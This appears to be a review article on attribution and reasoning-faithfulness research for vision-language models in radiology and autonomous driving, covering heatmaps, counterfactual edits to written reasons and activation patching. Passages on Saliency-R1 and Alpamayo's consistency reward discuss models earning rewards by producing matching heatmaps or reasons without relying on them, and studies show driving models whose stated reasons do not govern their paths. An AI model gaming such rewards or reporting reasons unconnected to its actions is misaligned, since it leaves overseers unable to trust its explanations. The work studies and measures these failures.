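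MedFocus returned the whole film far less often when models reasoned step by step. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models engage more consistently with the anatomy, but the formula could also explain the result. It adds up the drops over all the tokens and ignores the increases, so random fluctuations can only push the total up. In an answer of 200 tokens, an average drop of about 0.0014 per token, or 0.14% of the token's probability, is enough to reach the cut-off of 0.29.

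Summing over a long answer also hides which step went wrong. In one published example, a film showed metal from a bone repair near the left shoulder. Asked whether such metal was present, Gemma3-4B correctly answered "Yes", but its reasoning described a metal plate running from the breastbone to the ribs. MedFocus can show how much each word depends on a region, and here the words of the MedGemma models depended more on the shoulder area. Doing the same for every sentence of a long answer takes a full set of extra runs.

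### Following the reasoning as the model writes

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to make this fast enough to watch live. Its method, vStream, first divides the image into 16 to 128 regions by grouping patches with similar features in DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. The effect of region $k$ on a reasoning step is the drop in the step's log-probability when the language model can no longer attend to the region's visual tokens. This is close to MedFocus's measure, except that it blocks attention inside the model instead of changing the pixels.

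Measuring every region this way would take one extra run per region. Kang and colleagues measured it for 2,000 training examples, with 32 random combinations of blocked regions each, and then trained a very simple predictor. For each region and each reasoning step, it takes the average attention $f_h$ that each head paid to the region and computes a weighted sum:

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{h} w_h f_h$$

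A model with 28 layers of 28 heads needs only 784 weights, and it already computes the attention values when it generates the text. Training took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

The researchers ranked each image's regions by predicted effect and by measured effect, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. On Qwen3-VL-8B, vStream scored 0.72. AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention layers, scored 0.71 but took about a hundred times as long. Random scores reached 0.31 instead of the expected value of about 0. A likely reason is that large regions receive more of any score and also have larger effects, so part of every method's result probably reflects region size.

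Attention averaged over all heads scored 0.40. Weighting the heads made it nearly as good as the methods that need more compute. Some heads carry useful information about which regions matter, and averaging obscures it. This may help explain why Holland and colleagues found nothing useful in attention maps, while Xiong and colleagues' best single head found part of the evidence.

Kang and colleagues used the maps for each step to compare reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers. In failed reasoning, the important regions kept changing. A measure of this change, taken 30% of the way through the reasoning, predicted failure with a score of 0.69, where chance is 0.5. That is too weak to justify stopping a model, but it might help an engineer choose which cases to look at first.

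The evidence on invented objects is less consistent. In their main tests, Kang and colleagues found that when a model named an object that wasn't in the photograph, its attribution stayed concentrated on one place throughout. But in discussing failures, they report that the maps for invented content often become diffuse. If both happen, neither pattern can serve as a test by itself.

Kang and colleagues trained the predictor only on examples that the model had answered correctly, a weakness similar to MedGround-Bench's. They warn that the predictor may be less reliable on examples the model got wrong, and its predictions did get worse about 20% of the way into reasoning that eventually failed. Blocking a region's tokens also doesn't remove all information about the region, because the image encoder has already mixed some of it into neighbouring tokens.

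There are only a few examples for X-rays. Without retraining on medical images, the maps picked out the kidneys on CT scans and a pacemaker on a chest X-ray. Because the regions come from the image itself, they can include a pacemaker, which MedFocus's list cannot. But a predictor that Kang and colleagues trained only on mathematical diagrams scored 0.54 on scanned documents, compared with 0.70 for one trained on documents, so a hospital would probably need to train its own predictor.

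### Rewarding a model for where its heatmap falls

The methods so far leave the model unchanged, but *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a heatmap to change it. This map also needs no extra runs. A transformer's final scores are a sum of many contributions, some of which come directly from particular visual tokens through attention. The map for a word shows how much each visual token added directly to that word's score. It leaves out anything that reached the word indirectly, through other tokens or through the layers between attention steps.

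For a model that reasons before it answers, Gong and colleagues wanted the part of the image that shaped the answer by way of the reasoning. They multiply the attention from reasoning to image by the attention from answer to reasoning:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{\text{image}\to\text{answer}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{image}\to\text{reasoning}}\;\mathcal{A}_{\text{reasoning}\to\text{answer}}$$

If the model writes a long explanation and then answers without using it, the second factor is small and the map stays faint.

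They tested the maps for single words by deleting the highest-valued pixels and measuring how probable the model's original text remained, on a scale from 0 (blank image) to 100 (intact image). On a set of captioned photographs, deleting the top 5% of pixels lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score to 70.96 with their maps, 76.42 with AttnLRP and 84.44 with raw attention.

They then used the heatmap in a training reward. They collected 8,080 questions about everyday images, documents and charts, each with a box around the area needed for the answer. The model writes eight answers to each question. An answer earns one point for being correct, one for the right format, and a fraction of a point equal to the share of its heatmap that falls inside the box. The training method, GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

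On test questions from the same collection, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.26% to 30.08% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training without the heatmap reward gave 25.32%. Accuracy improved on most of the ten benchmarks, for example from 84.0% to 88.2% on questions about charts, and fell slightly on one. Training with the heatmap reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, gave an average accuracy on nine of the benchmarks that was only 0.6% lower than with all three rewards. So the models do seem to learn something about images from the heatmap reward, and not only how to produce tidy maps. Gong and colleagues did not test medical images.

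This kind of training makes the map less reliable for finding the cause of an error. The map was evidence about the model because nobody had trained the model to produce a particular one. Once the reward depends on the map, the model can earn it by using the right area, or by routing more of its direct contributions through that area while other information still reaches the answer by routes the map leaves out. The score for overlap with the box would rise in both cases. If a hospital trained a model this way on films with boxes around effusions, the model might learn to produce maps centred on the fluid while still relying on drains. Painting out the drain and asking the question again would still reveal that reliance.

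## Written reasons in radiology and driving compared with what the model did

The cause of an error seems easier to find from written reasons than from heatmaps. A heatmap can only mark an area, and MedFocus can only choose from a list of body parts, but a sentence can name anything, such as a chest drain or a red light. Reasons written after an answer cannot have caused it, but many models now write their reasons first. Those reasons are part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so they could influence it.

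Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models that reason, sets two conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning and the answer must support the same position throughout, and the reasoning must affect the outcome. To test the second condition, researchers insert reasoning that argues for a different position and see whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. With a chest X-ray, they could keep the image the same, replace "there is fluid at the left base" with "the left base is clear" in the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

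Researchers can also change the evidence and let the model write new reasons, as Ding and colleagues did when they edited out the details that a model had cited. This shows whether the text reports what influenced the output, while editing the text shows whether the text itself influenced it. A model could describe the evidence accurately in text that has no effect on its answer, if it derives the text and the answer separately from the image.

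### Hints in chest X-ray questions

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to the text or image of chest X-ray questions, including planted cues. They then scored six VLMs' written reasoning on three axes: clinical fidelity (whether the reasoning is medically sound), causal attribution (whether it credits what influenced the answer) and confidence calibration (whether its tone of certainty is justified).

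Suppose someone adds a hint to the question that the X-ray shows an effusion, and the model's answer changes from "No" to "Yes". Faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

Moll and colleagues also had four radiologists rate explanations, to check their evaluator against human judgement. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which compares how two raters order pairs of explanations. A value of 1 means that the raters agree on every pair, and 0 means that they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The evaluator's agreement with the radiologists was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. Leaving ties aside, these values correspond to the same order in about 84%, 69% and 55% of pairs. All three values were within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves, so some radiologists must have agreed with one another about as little on confidence.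 Moll and colleagues advise caution with the confidence axis.

Cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image did. This fits Kale and Bajwa's finding that rewording the question could change how often a model reported an effusion. Models that acknowledged a planted cue did not necessarily base their reasoning on the film.

Some open models matched the proprietary ones on final-answer accuracy, but the proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and the open ones 1.4%. The gap in fidelity was much smaller, at 36.1% against 31.7%. A hospital that compared models by accuracy alone would miss the difference in attribution. Even 25.0% is low, and an investigator should expect an open model's written reasons to reveal almost nothing about a hint that swayed its answer. The proprietary models write more informative reasons, but their makers keep the weights private, so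 outsiders can't check those reasons against the model's gradients or activations.

### The case for reasoning in driving models

Driving developers also want models to write out their reasoning because they expect it to improve the driving. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA argues that models trained only to imitate recorded drivers are still fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few examples to imitate. Written reasoning would let a model consider alternatives before it acts. It would also give engineers a readable rationale, a way to cross-check the plan while the car is moving, and something else to reward in training.

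The Alpamayo models write one sentence, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, linking a driving decision to its cause. An example is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A separate network, the action expert, then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It starts from random accelerations and steering curvatures, written $a_0$, and improves them in ten steps:

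$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\,v(a_t,\, o,\, \text{Reason})$$

Here $o$ stands for the camera images and the car's recent motion, and $v$ is the correction that the network computes from $o$ and the sentence at each step. Training on recorded drives scores a path the same way whichever input the network used to predict it. If the images and recent motion are enough to predict the path, training does little to make the network use the sentence.

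NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that only predicted paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These comparisons support training with written reasons, but they don't show that the reason the model writes while driving affects the path the car takes. Learning to write about causes might instead improve the network's internal representation of the scene, which the action expert can use without the written reason.

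NVIDIA then added reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for the quality of the reasoning, the quality of the path, and the match between the two. Consistency between reasoning and action rose by 37%, and the quality of the reasoning, as scored by a large reasoning model, rose by 45%. The reward for matching has the same weakness as Saliency-R1's reward for heatmaps, because the model can earn it either by following its written reasoning or by writing reasoning that describes the path it was going to take anyway. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compares several training rewards for driving reasons, including one that tests the reasons by substituting others. That reward comes closer to rewarding reasons for their effect on the driving than a reward for agreement does.

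The paper describes the full training recipe, but the two studies that later tested both released models report that Alpamayo-R1 was trained without reinforcement learning and that its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, was trained with it.

### Reasons written after the fact

The training sentences may be rationalisations. NVIDIA had people label part of the data and GPT-5 label the rest. Both identified possible causes from the two seconds of video before the decision, and could then use the next six seconds to establish what the driver did. GPT-5 also received the car's actual path. NVIDIA separates identifying causes from establishing the action to prevent explanations based on causes that weren't yet visible.

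In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people rate explanations that an annotating model had written with and without access to the car's actual future path. Severe hallucinations appeared in 50.0% of the explanations written with the path and 29.0% of those written without it. In one example, the model justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't there. A driving model trained on such explanations learns to write convincing reasons for whatever the car is about to do.

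### Planning scores with and without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, first proposed that a model's written reasoning might not affect its driving plan. They built a training set of about 50,000 driving samples and fine-tuned several versions of the same VLM on it, one with all the information and the others with some of it removed. Besides the camera images, the full version received what they call priors, a text giving the car's speed, recent positions and navigation goal. The table shows scores out of 100 for planning three seconds ahead.

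| Images | Priors | Written reasoning | Score against recorded driving | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| yes | yes | no | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| no | yes | no | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| yes | no | yes | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, did not change the scores, but removing the priors lowered them sharply. Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between reasoning and planning. Song and colleagues concluded that such models plan from the priors and produce reasoning as a by-product. They called this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

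The researchers also intervened on models that had finished training. In two of them, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre changed sides. One of the two had been trained with reinforcement learning, and its written reasoning still correctly supported the original direction in every sample they inspected. In a separate test on the full version from the table's first row, replacing the written decision with an incompatible one from another scene left the score against recorded driving at 92.39.

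The test favours the priors, though, because most cars go on doing roughly what they were doing over three seconds, and a model can extrapolate that from speed and position. NVIDIA claims its largest gains in rare situations, where extrapolation should fail and reasoning would help. An unchanged score also doesn't prove that the path stayed the same, because two different paths can both be good.

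### Five edits to the model's own sentence

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly measured the movement of the path in four published models, without retraining them. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 work as described above. AutoVLA writes its path as tokens straight after its reasoning. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning token, from which another network generates the path.

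For each scene, the researchers let the model write its reasons, edited them, and had the model plan again from the edited text with everything else unchanged. They used five edits:

- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, for instance turning "nudge left" into "nudge right".
- Negate uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear.
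- Swap inserts a decision from a different scene.

To compare two paths, they used average displacement error (ADE). If $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the positions of the car at step $i$ on the two paths, and each path has $H$ steps, then

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\lVert w_i - w'_i\rVert$$

If two paths start together and drift steadily to 2 m apart, their average displacement error (ADE) is about 1 m. Their final displacement error (FDE), the distance between their end points, is 2 m. Researchers normally use both measures to compare a planned path with a human driver's. Manalu and colleagues compared two paths from the same model, so a large value means that the edit moved the path, but not whether the new path is better or worse.

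A model may react to a change of wording even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each set of reasons, measured how far the paraphrase moved the path, and subtracted that from the effect of the edit. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 m.

They also blanked the cameras, and each model's response gives a scale for its other results. The table shows the ADE in metres after subtracting the paraphrase effect, with the response to blank cameras in the last column. The first two rows come from 799 scenes in the DriveLM collection, and the others from 349 events in NVIDIA's own driving data.

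| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

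The paths from AutoVLA and ORION depended mostly on whether normal text was present. Deleting AutoVLA's reasons on DriveLM moved its path by 0.450 m, but reversing the decision with the template moved it by only 0.016 m. For ORION, the mistake edit moved the path no more than a paraphrase did.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. It barely reacted when the sentence disappeared, and it reacted to all three edits that changed the meaning. The largest effect, from the mistake edit, was

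$$\frac{0.639\ \text{m}}{3.28\ \text{m}} = 0.195$$

or 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues read this as weak coupling between reasoning and action.

Whether 19.5% is small depends on how far the edits should have moved the path. Nudging left rather than right around an obstacle may shift a car by less than a metre, so an average change of 0.639 m could mean the path fully followed the edit. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes evenly to a stop over 6.4 seconds ends up 32 m short of one that keeps its speed, so for an edit like that, the average change of 2.09 m at the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path would be slight. The average mixes both kinds of decision. Displacement also has no direction, so a path that moved 0.6 m the wrong way would count the same as one that moved 0.6 m in line with the edited sentence. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change that can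 send a path almost anywhere, which makes the effect of any text edit look modest.

### Erasing the object that the reasons cite

Manalu and colleagues then changed the evidence that models cited for their plans. If a model cited a parked truck, for example, they erased the truck from every camera frame and ran the model again. Lotfinia and colleagues recommended a similar experiment for X-rays that removes one finding and leaves the rest of the film unchanged.

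Removing an object convincingly means removing its traces too. Five people rated three editing programs on realism, removal of the object, removal of its shadows and reflections, and preservation of the rest of the picture. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the runner-up averaged 3.65. The researchers discarded any scene that still showed traces of the removed object, such as the glow of a car's tail lights. That left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

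In the new runs, the models stopped citing the erased object. This is good evidence that their text depends on the image, unlike that of the models that described X-rays nobody had sent. But the path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the pairs by hand but don't say how many had such mismatches, so it isn't clear how common they are.

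### Left in the text, right on the road

In a simpler test that needed no editing, the researchers took the scenes where a model's own reasons committed it to the left or the right and checked which side the planned path ended on.

AutoVLA went in the direction it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, while a coin flip would match about half the time. The typical end points for "left" and "right" were 7.06 m apart for AutoVLA and 0.01 m apart for Alpamayo-1.5.

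AutoVLA's text matches its path better than that of any other model, but changing the meaning of the text hardly changes the path. Both may follow from the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as part of its input. Its 187 matches are evidence that text and path are associated, but the edits show that little of this association comes from the text influencing the path.

Alpamayo-1.5's 71 matches also call for caution, because the test measures sideways position relative to the car's starting direction. A car that travels 60 m along a left-hand bend with a radius of 200 m ends up about $60^2/(2 \times 200) = 9$ m to the left. If the model wrote "nudge right" and moved half a metre to the right within its lane, the path would still end about 8.5 m to the left, and the test would record a contradiction. AutoVLA's 7 m separation suggests that its stated directions were mostly turns, which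 are easy to tell apart by end point. If Alpamayo-1.5's were mostly small adjustments, the shape of the road would affect the end points much more than the adjustments did.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes software that compares Alpamayo-1.5's sentences with its paths. A language model that judged consistency from raw coordinates mistook ordinary curves for lane changes. Giving it the path's position relative to the lane raised the F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the judging model. The F1 score accounts for both missed mismatches and false alarms.

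Yu and colleagues checked 100 cases with sound sentences by hand and found that the path matched the sentence in 74. This is a much higher rate than 71 of 155, but the samples differ. Their 100 cases include decisions about speed and lane keeping, and they left out 50 cases with unsound sentences, many of them about lane changes. Both samples contain many real mismatches.

### Conflicting results for Alpamayo-1.5

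In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) labelled the objects in recorded driving scenes by their role. A green light that lets the car proceed is active, a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing is dormant, and a car parked out of the way is a distractor. From these labels they built 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would have stopped if the light had been red, along with 1,000 reference paths for the altered scenes.

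The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the path (−0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 planned fairly accurate paths but got only 36.9% of the questions right, 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the same family as its base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA's consistency reward taught the model to produce only explanations that fit ordinary driving, which hurt its answers about unusual cases. They compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning and retrained none of them, so this remains a hypothesis. The scores also don't measure faithfulness, since a model could answer questions badly and still act on the explanation it writes.

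The researchers tested faithfulness on a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced Alpamayo-1.5's own sentence with five others, including ones that called for an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. The path did not change, even after they hid the images and the car's recent motion, which left the sentence as the only source of information about the scene. This result is strange if the model reads the sentence at all, and it would also occur if the inserted text never reached the action expert.

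Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), at Uber, got quite different results in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the model's written reason at every planning step as the car drove through the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they inserted text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo-1.5 had travelled 20.1 m less than in matched runs without the insertion. In their single-step tests, putting the model's own sentence back through the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure wasn't causing the effect.

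| Study | Scenes | Inserted text | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chembu and colleagues | one recorded scene | five conflicting plans | none |
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded events | the decision rewritten | 0.64 m on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues | an empty simulated road | a car ahead, at every step | 20.1 m less travelled after 5.9 s |

The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. In Nguyen and colleagues' single-step test, the false sentence about a car shortened the planned path by only 0.39 m over two seconds, an effect about as small as those Manalu and colleagues reported. When the sentence is repeated at every step, each new plan starts from the lower speed the last one produced, and the small reductions add up to 20 m.

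The images also affected the driving, and inserted text had more effect when the visual evidence was weaker. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road while inserting text that said the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the inserted text, the car stopped every time. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real camera footage, so a simulator's graphics probably weaken the visual evidence in all of these tests, and Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

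A method for steering Alpamayo provides separate evidence that its path depends on the sentence. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) computes the action expert's correction twice, with and without the sentence, and combines the results:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

A weight $w$ of 1 gives the normal path, a weight of 0 ignores the sentence, and weights above 1 exaggerate its influence. If the sentence had no effect, the two corrections would be identical and changing $w$ would do nothing. But adjusting $w$ improved driving in NVIDIA's simulator and on Waymo's benchmark, so the sentence must matter in at least some scenes. The unchanged path in Chembu and colleagues' scene therefore can't be taken as representative of the model in general.

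Two of the intervention studies also suggest that NVIDIA's reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of the text in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, swapping the decision moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.070 m and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.475 m. However, the two models also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data.

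Nguyen and colleagues observed that ORION's text matched its speed well, but a sentence that made the model brake had the same effect when its words were shuffled. Repeating the single word "depicts" made it brake almost twice as hard.

### What an investigator can do with unused reasons

Suppose a car fails to slow for a pedestrian, and its log reads "slow down for the pedestrian". The information about the pedestrian reached the part of the model that writes, so the fault is probably in the link to the action expert or in the action expert itself. Like the probes that Kale and Bajwa trained on activations, the sentence shows that the information was present, even if it didn't affect the path. If the log reads "keep speed, the road is clear", the cause is harder to identify. The model may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have written a stock sentence while planning from other information.

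An investigator can test whether a false sentence in the model's reasoning contributed to a failure by correcting it and having the model plan again from the same images. If a car that had failed to brake now brakes, the sentence contributed. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar on a simulated suburban road, where Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With text telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The new text both removed the imaginary obstacles and told the car to go, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A neutral sentence, such as one about following an empty lane, would be a better test.

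A mismatch between the written reason and the path can also serve as a warning, even if the text has no effect on the path. Among Yu and colleagues' 100 cases with sound reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). Most of the mismatched paths were safe, though, so a car that stopped at every mismatch would stop too often.

The check fails if the sentence itself is wrong. A third of Yu and colleagues' 150 sentences were unsound, mostly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Only 16 of the 42 sentences about lane changes were sound, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping to the lane. Wrong sentences are most dangerous in a model that acts on them, as the collisions with the simulated pedestrian show. Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off. When a model follows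 its written reasons, they explain its driving accurately, but it also acts on any mistakes in them. A model that ignores its reasons avoids acting on those mistakes, but the reasons don't explain its driving.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reasons outside the planner, which avoids the question of whether the planner reads them. A VLM fills in a sheet of facts, such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance the car can travel before it has to stop. The planner proposes paths without seeing the sheet, and simple rules then reject any path that contradicts a fact on it. If a car stops because the sheet lists a red light, an engineer can check that entry against the camera image.

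The benefit for driving is less certain. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the rules raised the score by 2.4 points. They scored 2.0 points higher than a control that altered the same frames without consulting the facts, but the uncertainty range for that margin includes zero. With perfect facts taken from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and clearly above zero. Errors in the facts seem to be a large part of the problem, since the VLM missed about a third of the red lights in real camera frames. If a car ran one of those lights, someone checking the sheet could at least see that the light was missing.

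## Tracing an invented object to parts of the network

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a stove and a sink but no refrigerator, and a VLM answers "Yes" when asked "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" To find out why, an engineer can blank out the photograph, draw a heatmap or read the model's reasons. If the model's weights are public, the engineer can also search the network for the parts that produced the "Yes". It helps to know which stage of the task went wrong before starting that search.

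### Failing to see, to recognise or to recall

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorts a model's wrong answers by asking it further questions. The original questions, such as which area the insect in a photograph is native to, require a fact as well as a picture. A model can fail because the picture is too poor, because it doesn't recognise the insect, or because it recognises the insect but doesn't produce the fact.

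The researchers first test recognition by asking whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth, then asking the same about three other insects. The model passes only if it says yes to the right name and no to the three wrong ones. If it passes but got the original question wrong, they ask that question again with the moth's name in it. If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact but didn't retrieve it when it had to identify the moth from the picture. If it fails again, they class the fact as unknown to the model.

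The photographs were clear, so Vo and colleagues had to create examples of the model failing to see. They blurred, compressed and shrank each picture in steps, and kept the first version on which the model failed the recognition test.

Four open models were tested on 6,979 questions that none of the models could answer from a blank white image. The best success rate was 34.9% on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 20.8% on plants and animals. Facts the model did not know were usually the largest group, at 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals. Facts the model could produce only when given the name made up 13% to 21%.

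The researchers then trained probes to predict these outcomes from activations recorded after the model had processed the picture and question but before it wrote anything. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. Random guessing scores roughly the percentage of cases in the category the probe is looking for, so each decision has its own baseline.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe before the answer | Random guess |
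|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the thing shown? | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| If not, is the picture degraded or the thing unknown? | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| If so, will the answer be right? | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| If the answer is wrong, is the fact missing or only not recalled? | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because all the pictures in one group were damaged and none in the other were, so a probe that only detected blur would do very well. The last row is hardly better than guessing, so the probes could not distinguish a missing fact from one that the model failed to recall.

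Vo and colleagues also used the predicted failure to decide whether GPT-5 should repair the picture, name the thing shown, rewrite the question or supply a relevant fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most settings the largest part of the gain came from supplying facts, which would probably have helped on many questions whatever the probe predicted. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right, and the researchers call them operational diagnostics, not causal ground truth.

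Answering the refrigerator question takes no outside facts, so this scheme counts a false "yes" to an object as a failure of recognition, just like a "yes" to the wrong moth. Finding out why the model failed requires intervening inside it.

### Noise on the picture, with one component restored

POPE, a benchmark from 2023, consists of questions like the one about the refrigerator. Its hardest part, the adversarial split, has 3,000 questions. Half are about objects in the picture, and half are about absent objects that often appear together with those objects, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

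Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used this split in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* to look for the parts of five models that contribute to a false "Yes". Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token separately. Liu and colleagues count each attention step and each MLP as one component, so a model with 36 layers has 72 components.

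Their method, activation patching, takes one photograph and one question through several runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the ordinary photograph, and the software stores the output of every component.
2. In the corrupt run, the software adds random noise to all the visual tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the tokens themselves, and accuracy falls to about 50%.
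3. In the patched run, the visual tokens are still noisy, but the software overwrites the output of one component with the output stored from the clean run. Everything after that component is computed from the altered values.
4. The software repeats the third step for every component.

After each run, the researchers read off the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities:

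$$\Delta = \text{logit(correct token)} - \text{logit(incorrect token)}$$

For the refrigerator, the correct token is "No", so $\Delta$ is the margin $m$ from the effusion example with its sign reversed. The indirect effect of a component is the change that its restoration makes, and the total effect is the change that the whole picture makes:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}, \qquad \mathrm{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

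Suppose a model correctly says there is no refrigerator in one kitchen, with $\Delta = 3.0$. Adding noise lowers $\Delta$ to 0.2. Restoring the MLP in layer 20 raises it to 1.6, so the indirect effect is 1.4, half of the total effect of 2.8. In a second kitchen, the model wrongly says "Yes", with $\Delta = -2.0$. Noise again gives 0.2, and restoring the same MLP gives $-0.9$. The indirect effect is now $-1.1$, because restoring the MLP moved the model back toward its wrong answer.

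These figures are reliable only if they are computed from the right tokens. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, point out that the vocabulary of LLaVA-1.5-7B has separate entries for "yes" and "Yes", with and without a space in front. On 9,000 POPE questions, the model generated only the capitalised entries with a space. Comparing the lower-case entries without a space misclassified 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers on the adversarial split as "yes". The F1 score fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers had not changed. An indirect effect computed from the wrong pair of entries could mislead in the same way.

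### Two groups of components in five models

Liu and colleagues patched Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3, using 1,000 questions for each model. The models wrongly answered "Yes" for 12.6% to 15.9% of absent objects. For each component, the researchers compared the normalised indirect effects on correct answers with those on wrong ones. They kept components where the difference was statistically reliable and larger than 0.3 standard deviations, which left 26 to 48 per model.

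Components with a larger effect on correct answers are called the visual grounding pathway and are mostly in the middle and later layers. Those with a larger effect on wrong answers are called the hallucination pathway and are mostly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. The proportions vary a great deal between models, with 21 grounding and 6 hallucination components in InternVL3-8B and 18 and 30 in LLaVA.

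The mean indirect effect of the grounding components changed sign, as the MLP's did in the example. Across the five models, it was between +0.13 and +1.59 on correct answers and between −0.07 and −1.08 on wrong answers. The hallucination components showed no consistent change. Liu and colleagues infer that when a model invents an object, the visual evidence is still present, but the components that normally carry it carry the model's non-visual leaning instead.

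Much of the sign change follows from the arithmetic, though. When the answer is wrong, the clean run favours the wrong token, and patching copies from that run. Any component that carries a good part of the clean run's result will therefore push $\Delta$ down, and restoring all the components at once would reproduce the wrong "Yes" exactly. So the sign change shows that these components carry the model's conclusion, right or wrong, but not how that conclusion came to be wrong.

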